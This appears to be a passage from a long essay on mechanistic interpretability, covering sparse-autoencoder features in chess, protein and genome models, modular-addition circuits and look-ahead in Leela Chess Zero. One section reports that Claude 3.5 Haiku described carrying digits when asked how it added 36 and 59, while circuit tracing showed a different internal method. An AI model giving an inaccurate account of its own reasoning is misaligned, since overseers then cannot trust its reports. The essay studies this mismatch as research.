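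A machine-designed experiment is easier to check than a strange chess plan, because a laboratory can build it and see whether it produces the predicted result. Physicists can therefore trust a design before they can explain it. But one successful test doesn't show them which part made the design work or how to design the next one. For that they need something more like the concept the grandmasters were trying to learn.

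Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* describes a future in which people never gain this kind of understanding. The essay warns that AI systems may produce so many discoveries, in such unfamiliar terms, that no human institution can evaluate or apply them. It distinguishes this problem from that of seeing inside a network, since even a fully visible system could produce a theory that nobody can follow.

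The essay also contains a good reason to doubt that people must always understand a discovery for it to be useful. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over the past 70 years, though scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Clinical trials can show that a drug helps without explaining why. The essay responds that metformin came out of a long series of human experiments, which gave people some idea of what they were dealing with. This distinction is fair, but it supports testing AI discoveries more thoroughly and does not show that they will be unusable. The danger seems greatest where tests are slow or expensive, because people would have to choose which discoveries to test without understanding any of them.

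Hewitt and colleagues instead propose inventing new words for machine concepts, because an existing word carries its human meaning, as the name "sentiment neuron" did. Schut and colleagues agree that a truly novel concept might need a new term, although they avoided the problem by teaching with puzzles. To demonstrate their proposal, Hewitt and colleagues added new words to a language model's vocabulary and used them to control the length and variety of its answers.

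Those experiments show that a new word can help people give a model precise instructions. But people already understand length and variety, so the experiments don't test whether a word can teach people a concept they lack. A name for the concept behind the bishop move would make it easier to discuss, but players would still have to learn from examples which positions it covers, as the grandmaster did. Even the researchers who found the concept can't define it.

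## Breaking a network into sparse features when no list of concepts exists

Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's concepts by comparing the lines it chose with the lines it rejected, so they could find only concepts that distinguish the two. Researchers can instead break all the activations in a layer into simpler parts, then work out what each part means. This doesn't require a list of concepts, and it works even on a model of DNA, where there are no good or bad moves to compare.

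### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many of a network's neurons, the units that each produce one activation, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) examined a small version of ESM-2, a protein model. Each of its layers has 320 neurons, and at most 46 in any layer clearly matched a known biological concept.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across several neurons. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but represents three concepts, using these directions:

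**d**₁ = (1, 0), **d**₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), **d**₃ = (−0.6, −0.8)

All three concepts affect the first neuron and two of them affect the second, so neither neuron has a single meaning. If only one concept applies, the two activations together still show which one, because they lie along its direction. But if the first two concepts both apply at strength 1, the activations add up to (0.4, 0.8), and measuring along either concept's direction gives 0.4 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

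### How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to find such directions. It converts the activations **x** into a longer list of values, keeps the *K* largest, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the activations from what is left:

**z** = Top-*K*(*W*<sub>E</sub>**x** + **b**<sub>E</sub>)

**x̂** = *W*<sub>D</sub>**z** + **b**<sub>D</sub>

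*W*<sub>E</sub> and *W*<sub>D</sub> are tables of weights, and **b**<sub>E</sub> and **b**<sub>D</sub> are lists of constants. Each entry of **z** gives the strength of one sparse feature, and the matching column of *W*<sub>D</sub> is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimize the rebuilding error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². Some versions replace the fixed *K* with a penalty on the total size of the values in **z**.

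In the example with two neurons, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three directions, its constants are zero and *K* is 1. If the activations are (−1.1, 1.7), the three features score −1.1, 2.02 and −0.70. The autoencoder keeps only the second and rebuilds the activations as 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8), or about (−1.21, 1.62). One feature has replaced two hard-to-read numbers, with an error of about 7% of the length of the original.

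A transcoder uses the same formulas as an autoencoder, but researchers train it to predict the output of one step of the network's computation from that step's input. It therefore approximates what the network does with information, whereas an autoencoder shows what information is present at some point in the network.

### Naming features in a chess network

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies these methods to a version of Leela Chess Zero that learned from self-play. This version is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it plays at grandmaster level even without search. It has 15 layers and holds 1,024 activations for each of the 64 squares. In each layer, an attention module moves information between squares, and then a component called an MLP processes each square separately.

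The researchers trained a transcoder for every MLP, with 16,384 features, 30 of which are active on any square. They also built a similar sparse replacement for every attention module, which shows where on the board the information came from. Together, the replacements have almost half a million features. The researchers trained them on positions from Lichess games, so the features come from positions that people reached, even though the network learned without human games.

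The researchers named each feature by looking at the squares where it was most active. Three chess players also rated features and neurons from 1 to 5 on how consistent their patterns of active squares were. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and single neurons 2.05. The players rated the patterns of transcoder features as more complex than those of neurons, so the features didn't score higher just because they were simpler.

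For some features, the researchers turned the name into a rule a program could check. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that fit the rule. Recall is the share of rule-fitting squares where the feature is active.

| Name of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's knight | 100% | 100% |
| Square the predicted move goes to | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| Squares the player's knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
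| Opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| Squares of the same colour as the player's king | 100% | 8.6% |
| Square the predicted move starts from | 88.0% | 1.7% |

The last feature's precision is far above chance, since a random square would be the starting square only once in 64 tries. But in 1,000 positions, each with one starting square, a feature with these scores would be active on only about 17 starting squares and two other squares. Those 17 must differ from the other 983 in some way that the name doesn't describe. For example, the feature might respond only to a particular piece in a particular kind of attack.

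Low recall therefore means a name is too broad. When the feature is active, its name usually describes the square correctly. But the name is almost useless for predicting when the feature will be active, and the network may still represent a move when the feature is inactive. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network makes finer distinctions than their rules do.

### Tracing a missed checkmate

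In one position, White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). The network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. It gives 35.8% to taking a knight with a pawn (fxg7+) and 26.1% to another queen capture (Qxd7). This failure is unusual, because the network solved 99.6% of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles.

To trace the decision, Lin and colleagues removed each active feature's contribution, one at a time, and recorded how the probability of a move changed. They kept the 200 features with the largest effects on each move. They then linked two features if removing the earlier one changed the later one's activity by more than 10%.

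The checkmate works because White's bishop on d3 protects the queen when it lands on h7. Three attention features carry information about the bishop from d3 to h7. Blocking this route in all three lowered the probability of Qxh7+ from 28.75% to 23.35%, and subtracting the features' contributions twice lowered it to 0.7%. The researchers conclude that features in different layers have similar functions, so the network can partly compensate for losing any one of them. However, subtracting a contribution once removes it, and subtracting it again pushes the activations in the opposite direction, so the fall to 0.7% exaggerates how much the network normally depends on these features.

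Another feature marks the squares that an opposing rook defends. It was active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook's path to h7. When the researchers copied this activity to h7, as if the rook defended that square too, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.32%. This is better evidence that they named the feature correctly, because the queen's capture would be a bad move if the rook defended h7.

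The mistake involves White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate. The network gave Qxh7+ a probability of 91.7% when the researchers removed the pawn, and 90.6% when they left it in place but switched off a first-layer feature that detects it. They argue that the pawn makes the queen on h3 seem protected and the king safe from a rook. In their view, the network gives these defensive needs too much weight and ranks a cautious move above an immediate win.

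There is good evidence that the pawn causes the mistake, but less for this account of why. Switching off the feature that detects the pawn is almost the same as removing the pawn, so both should have the same effect, and they did. Changing features later in the supposed chain had much smaller effects. Removing the pawn changed the probability of checkmate by 63 percentage points, while changing a feature for queen exchanges raised it by 3.6 points. Moving a feature for rook threats from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of fxg7+ by 3.2 points. The trace therefore leaves most of the route from the pawn to the wrong move unexplained.

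The researchers also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's two leading moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of their combined features, or 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one of them. The network seems to evaluate different moves largely in parallel, whereas a human player usually considers them one at a time.

### Features in protein models

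Proteins are a harder test than chess, because people can look at a chessboard and see what a feature might mean, but most can't do the same with a string of amino acids. Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders with 10,240 features for each layer of ESM-2. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts label parts of proteins, such as binding sites.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 neurons. These counts overstate the features' advantage, because there are 32 times as many features as neurons. About 25% of features matched a concept, against 14% of neurons. The range of concepts is more informative, since the features covered 143 and the neurons only 15. *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, from a group at MIT, also found that features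 were easier to interpret than ESM-2's neurons for every sparse autoencoder and transcoder it tested.

Low recall had a different cause here than in chess. One feature was active on only two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, a stretch of protein hundreds of amino acids long. It was active nowhere else in the test set, so its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it, which raised the recall to 1. That is reasonable for a feature that marks the same spot in every domain of one kind. It would not fix the low recall of the chess feature for starting squares, which misses most of its examples altogether.

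As a control, the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights and trained new autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches in the original model depend on what it learned. However, hundreds of the new features were strongly associated with single amino acids. A feature can therefore have a clear meaning because of a pattern in the data, even if the model has learned nothing.

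Across the layers, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The rest could be real biology that nobody has catalogued, useful patterns without a simple description, or by-products of the method. The first is plausible because the catalogues are incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Motifs from Protein Language Model* (Hou, Liu and Shen, 2025) notes that databases list only a few hundred protein motifs, the short recurring patterns that help proteins function. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms when they predict a protein's properties but have no known function.

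Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the database. One of Simon and Zou's features marks a pattern called a Nudix box. It was highly active on one protein that lacked this label in Swiss-Prot but had it in another database, InterPro. This confirmed that the feature was right about the protein, though InterPro's curators already knew about the pattern.

### A virus feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome model trained on DNA from all forms of life. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, worked with the Arc Institute to train sparse autoencoders on one of the model's layers. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports features for the boundaries of the coding parts of genes, the sites where proteins that control genes attach, and elements of protein structure. Some of these features also marked the coding parts of genes in the woolly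 mammoth genome, which was not in the training data.

Another feature, number 19,746, seemed to detect prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It was also active on the fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store as a defence, even when the fragments were scrambled. The researchers took this as a sign that the model associates these stored fragments with viruses rather than memorising viral sequences. But it also means the feature can respond to a sequence's position as well as its contents, so "prophage" is an imprecise name.

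In *LAMBDA* (2026), Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health and several universities tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it was active in the right places, but in others it was noisy or responded to different regions. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. After they smoothed and filtered its signal, the feature averaged 0.636. A classifier they trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature carries information about prophages, but it is less reliable than a few clear examples had suggested.

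### From features to an Alzheimer's test

The Evo 2 feature pointed to something biologists already knew how to find, but features can also suggest new places to look. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes work on Pleiades, a model of DNA and its chemical marks. Its developer, Prima Mente, had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in the blood of 81 people, about half of them patients.

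Nine sparse features accounted for most of the model's success, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The team had expected chemical marks on the DNA to matter most for Alzheimer's, though cancer researchers already use fragment length. After this finding, the team built a much simpler statistical model from 11 measures of fragment length and tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

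This model had a 0.78 chance of ranking a random patient above a random person without the disease, compared with 0.55 for a model that used only the chemical marks and 0.5 for guessing. With 25 people, the estimates for both models are very uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for the chemical marks, so the two models may not really differ.

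Goodfire ran this test itself, and it was not a laboratory experiment. The company says that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, and that larger studies are under way. The features gave researchers a useful hypothesis about what to measure next, but it is still unknown whether they revealed anything about Alzheimer's.

### Limits of the method

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly. In every module of the chess network, the average error was less than 30% of the size of the original output and the features explained more than 60% of the variance, so up to 40% of the variance may be missing in the worst modules. Lin and colleagues ran their interventions on the original network, so the probabilities they report are its actual outputs. But if part of the reason for a move lies in what the features fail to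 rebuild, tracing the features can't reveal that part.

The features also depend on the demand for sparsity. Suppose a network represents "knight" and "gives check" separately. An autoencoder with only these two features must use both for a knight that gives check. If it has room for a third feature, "knight giving check", it can use that one alone, which frees a place among the *K* largest values. When one concept breaks up into several narrower features, researchers call it feature splitting. In a related effect, absorption, the general "knight" feature stops activating on knights that give check because the narrower feature now covers them. The general feature's recall falls even though the network still represents every knight, so low recall can come from the autoencoder rather than the network.

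The number of features is therefore partly the researchers' choice, and a second training run may divide the activations differently. Training starts from random values, and different sets of features can rebuild the same activations about equally well. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) cites a paper on this problem by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*. A feature is better evidence of how a network works if it reappears in autoencoders of different sizes and from different runs.

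Researchers may also favour features that look familiar. For each layer, Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot. This is a sensible way to find known biology, but it could discard an autoencoder that found more unknown biology. In chess, a rule that a program can check has to use terms people already understand. The players' ratings have a similar bias, since a feature can seem inconsistent to a player who doesn't recognise the pattern.

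Language models can describe features much faster than people can. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that GPT-5 described all 16,384 features of a larger protein model. This result isn't comparable to Simon and Zou's 20%, which counts only features that passed a test against a database. Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, describe 1,200 features, then checked whether the descriptions predicted how active each feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation was 0.72, so many of the descriptions were informative. Lin and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably describe their chess features.

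*Position* (2025) argues that researchers should use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts. The unnamed features are the natural place to look, but misreadings of them are the hardest to catch because there is no database or rule to check them against. Researchers can still test what such a feature does. For example, they could use an unnamed chess feature to find puzzles for grandmasters, as researchers did with AlphaZero's concepts.

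## How networks learn to add, and what a full explanation looks like

Researchers could explain only part of the chess network's missed checkmate, but they have worked out almost the whole calculation that networks use for a much simpler task, modular addition. This means adding two numbers and keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

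In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The network only predicts answers, so it isn't an agent, but nobody gave it a human method of adding.

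### Addition by rotation

The trained network represents each number as a point on a circle. With a modulus of 7, each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Adding the angles gives 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. This is correct because 5 + 4 = 9, and 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

The network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add the angles directly. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it combines the points using two identities from school trigonometry:

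cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then compares the result with the position of every possible answer *c*. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 if they coincide and smaller otherwise. Since neighbouring answers are close together on one circle, the network uses several circles with different step sizes. On the circle with frequency *k*, each step is *k* times as long as on the first. For modulus *p*, the total score of an answer is

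score(*c*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the scores are:

| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the nearest wrong answers score 0.62 and the right answer scores 1. With all three frequencies, every wrong answer scores −0.5, because a wrong answer that scores high on one circle scores low on the others.

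A single circle would be much less reliable with a modulus of 113, where the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

Larger moduli need few extra frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that a number of frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough. By their formula, seven random frequencies give at least an even chance that the correct answer modulo 113 will outscore every wrong one by more than a quarter of the correct answer's score. For a modulus of 12,769, thirteen frequencies are enough for the same chance.

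### Testing the explanation

Periodic patterns in the network's weights and activations suggested that it used this method, but the network might not have depended on those patterns. To test this, Nanda and colleagues replaced or removed parts of the calculation and measured the loss, the error that training reduces. Here the loss is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability.

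| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 MLP neurons with trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the outputs | 0.00000007 |
| Replace the outputs with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Remove the MLP activity along the ten directions for the five frequencies | 5.27 |

The ten directions are a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Without them, the network did worse than it would have by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers, which gives a loss of about 4.73. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs also increased the loss significantly. But the network improved when the researchers removed everything else, so the parts their formula left out were mostly noise. No one has come close to replacing a chess network's outputs with a formula in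 this way.

The explanation also accounted for a delayed jump in accuracy during training, called grokking. The network quickly learned the training pairs but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. To see what happened before the jump, the researchers tested versions of the network from throughout training, each with only the five frequencies and then without them.

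For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the rotation method developed alongside the memorised answers. Removing the frequencies increasingly harmed the network's performance on the training pairs, although its loss on unseen pairs barely changed. The loss on unseen pairs fell suddenly only after pass 9,400, as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, removed what the network had memorised.

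The sudden improvement therefore had a gradual cause that accuracy alone didn't show. But the researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network, so they couldn't have used this test to forecast the jump during the first training run. They say they have no general way to predict when such changes will happen.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that some details are predictable from the start. In its two-layer networks, each neuron begins with a random mixture of frequencies, and one gradually comes to dominate. When the starting values are small, the dominant frequency tends to be the one that starts out strongest and has the best-aligned input and output weights.

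### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that a small change in a network's design can lead it to learn a different method. They gave the name "clock algorithm" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had described. It requires the network to multiply values that depend on its two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do. When they trained a network with fixed attention, it seemed to use another method, which they named the pizza algorithm.

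The pizza algorithm takes the average of the two points on the circle, which is usually a point inside it. For any given answer, the averages of all the pairs with that sum lie on a line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza. The network therefore has to work out which line the average is on, and it can do this without multiplying its inputs. The score from each circle becomes

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

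The second part is the clock's score. The first part shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both pairs average to the centre, so the average doesn't distinguish them, although their sums are 8 and 10. A circle with a different step size can separate them. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, it was right 32.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% with three. The clock network was right every time with three.

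The researchers also found networks that arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves. If networks could reach the same answers by such different methods, explaining one network might reveal little about another.

### One algorithm or several

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) later found more similarities between these networks. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, they examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the inputs to the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape produced by averaging points on a circle. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks, and concluded that the clock, as originally described, "does not occur naturally in practice".

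This challenges Nanda and colleagues' account of how the network combines its two inputs, but not their evidence that it relies on five frequencies, since the tests of that evidence didn't depend on how the combining works. Two networks can differ even if their first layers share a shape. Zhong and colleagues found that their pizza network failed on opposite pairs when it had only one circle, while their clock network did not.

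McCracken and colleagues describe the common method more abstractly, as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. With a prime modulus such as 113, which has no smaller factors to use, the neurons for each frequency respond to a set of similar answers, and combining several frequencies singles out the right one. When the modulus was 66, which has smaller factors, networks preferred frequencies that matched those factors.

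Whether these networks all use one algorithm depends on how detailed the description has to be. Most of them are alike if described only in terms of circles and frequencies. But predicting which pairs a damaged network will get wrong requires more detail, because the clock and pizza algorithms fail differently.

He and colleagues provide some of this detail for their two-layer networks. Each neuron makes a noisy contribution to the scores of several answers, and most of the noise cancels when the contributions are added up. In an idealised version of their network, the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 are proportional to 2.5 for the right answer (2), 0.75 for 1 and 3, and −1 for the rest. The answers 1 and 3 score higher than the other wrong answers because they equal 4 + 4 and 5 + 5 modulo 7.

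Their account also implies that the networks depend only on the part of each neuron's response that stays the same when its input changes sign. To test this, the researchers replaced the response function in a trained network with squaring, which has this property, and the network still got every answer right. When they used cubing, which changes sign with its input, accuracy fell to 3.6%, no better than guessing among the 23 possible answers.

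*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks can multiply modulo a prime by replacing each number with an exponent and adding the exponents. For example, 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴ modulo 7. The exponents add up to 9, and subtracting 6 leaves 3, because the powers of 3 repeat every six steps. The product is therefore 3³, which is 6 modulo 7. Multiplication had looked much harder to explain than addition because earlier researchers looked for frequencies in the numbers themselves and found a confusing mixture, whereas the pattern is simple in the exponents. Othello-GPT's board was similarly hard to read until researchers changed the labels.

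### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models learn from text that contains many explanations of addition, so they might use the school method. Anthropic's researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in 2024. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes their technique in detail. The technique replaces the model's MLPs with a transcoder with millions of sparse features, and traces how these features affect one another.

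*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that the model adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path makes a rough estimate. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates another for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

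When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They also traced how it got 95 in that conversation and found the same features as before. The estimate takes the place of carrying, because it determines whether the answer is 85 or 95. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. Other differences between a model's stated and actual reasoning may have the same origin.

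Parts of this method are familiar. Many people know the sums of single digits by heart, and many can estimate a total before working it out. People less often do both at once and combine the results without carrying. The exact path is a form of modular addition, since the last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10.

To check that the original model used the feature for adding 6 and 9, the researchers had it complete a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The model used the feature to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit, but it doesn't show that the two paths are the whole calculation, because the transcoder reproduces the model's activations imperfectly and the method doesn't explain how the attention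 modules determine which tokens to take information from.

### Why no large agent has a full explanation

The modular addition network shows that people can understand an algorithm they wouldn't use themselves. It adds numbers such as 5 and 4 by comparing cosines at several frequencies, and anyone who knows trigonometry can follow each step. But several things made this network unusually easy to explain, and large agents lack most of them.

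Researchers could run the network on all 12,769 pairs, so they missed no cases. Nobody can test every chess position, let alone every situation an agent might meet on the open internet. The network also does only one task. Nanda and colleagues note that larger models use more and larger circuits (groups of components that work together on a task), and that even their small network took a lot of manual work to explain.

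Once the researchers saw periodic patterns, they could also describe them with mathematics that was already well developed. As the multiplication example shows, a simple method can look hopelessly complicated when described in the wrong terms, and no one knows the right terms for most of what a strong chess program or a language model does.

For large models, researchers mostly explain one response at a time. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's post about the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, says the company doesn't understand how its models do most of what they do.

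Some questions remain open even for modular addition. In McCracken and colleagues' experiments, the simplest networks use a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus. Networks that have another layer, or that learn their own representation of each number, use only a handful. The researchers can explain why a handful is enough, but not why either change makes the network stop using the rest.

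## Planning inside networks that play chess and Sokoban

A good move in a game often depends on what will happen several moves later. Leela Chess Zero's network plays strong chess even without a search, when it has to choose a move in a single pass through its layers. It may do this by recognising familiar patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. It may also compute future moves inside its layers and use them to choose the current one, which researchers call look-ahead.

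*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming sequences of possible future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them to guide what the agent does. This requires more than look-ahead, but a single network could do it without an external search algorithm.

### Future moves in a chess network

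*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a 15-layer version of Leela's network. It was trained to match the results of searches by an earlier version, so any internal shortcut to those results would have reduced its training error.

The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best continuation of at least three moves, counting both players' moves. They discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong, and also those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple patterns might be enough to solve them. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. A network that looks ahead would have to take the rook's move to h4 into account before recommending the knight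 move.

To test this with activation patching, Jenner and colleagues made a copy of each position with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so a superficial pattern was less likely to explain the difference. They patched in activations from the changed position, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the correct move's log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the move's probability.

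The square with the changed piece mattered most in the early layers, and the square where the first move lands mattered most in the last layers. In between, the square where the third move lands became important. Patching that square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle other than these three reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

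Information about the third move has to reach the first move's square. Each of Leela's attention modules has 24 heads that work in parallel, and each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights that set how much information every square takes from every other. In one head in layer 12, the weight linking the third move's square to the first move's was often large. When the researchers set this one weight to zero, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had much less effect.

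Other heads seem to compute what the third move would achieve. Each head's weights match how one type of piece moves, so a rook head links squares in the same row or column. In the example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of h4, except to the square the rook comes from. The network could still represent the rook's move but not what the rook would attack afterwards. Changes like this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried. Doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

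Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the square where the third move would land, given the first. It was 92% accurate after layer 12, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Accuracy would probably be lower in ordinary positions, where there may be several good continuations and no one knows which the network represents.

These results are strong evidence that Leela doesn't rely only on how a position looks now, but they don't show how general its look-ahead is. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. This is true of only 47% of the original puzzles, and the effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square. Part of the mechanism may therefore be specific to sacrifices.

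### How far ahead and along how many lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. Leela doesn't seem to have one circuit for all its look-ahead.

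Cruz also studied longer lines and found that in most types of five-move puzzle, patching the square of the fifth move measurably changed the network's choice. Cruz could still read the seventh move, which is the player's own fourth, with probes, but with low accuracy, and thinks this is close to the network's limit. The third, fifth and seventh moves seemed to depend on similar mechanisms, so the network may reuse some of what it has learned for moves at different distances.

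Probes could read the opponent's replies from the activations. But when a reply landed on a square that the other moves didn't land on, patching that square had no significant direct effect. This is puzzling because a good plan has to allow for the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse.

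Cruz used 609 puzzles with an alternative line to test whether the network considers more than one continuation. Corrupting the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network represents both lines, but a network that scored each first move separately would also switch when one score fell. The experiment doesn't show how thoroughly the network compares the lines, or whether it can drop one partway through and try another, as a search program can.

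### Reading a move before the last layer

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, so they couldn't tell how often it looks ahead and still gets the answer wrong. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examines the same network's failures using a method called the logit lens.

A network's output step turns the activations after the last layer into scores, or logits, for every possible move. The logit lens applies this step to the activations after an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. Leela rescales its activations within each layer, so Sandmann and colleagues set the later layers' contributions to zero but kept the rescaling. This gave them move probabilities for every layer, so they could make the layers play chess against one another.

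| Layer, counting from 0 | Rating in the tournament |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1,082 |
| 12 | 1,356 |
| 13 | 1,670 |
| 14 (final output) | 2,268 |

The steady rise in ratings suggests that the lens gives meaningful results for the earlier layers, even though they were never trained to produce moves directly. In one puzzle that Leela solves, the early layers favour captures, layer 9 favours a check that loses the queen, and layer 12 favours a quiet rook move. The correct move, a knight sacrifice, has a probability of 49% after layer 13 and 88% in the final output.

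### Forgotten puzzles

In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the right move has the highest probability in a middle layer but not in the output. In one of them, the right move is for Black to sacrifice the queen by capturing on b1. After layer 13, this capture has a probability of 57.0% and a quiet pawn move has 8.9%. In the output, the capture has 36.0% and the pawn move has 36.1%, so the network plays the pawn move.

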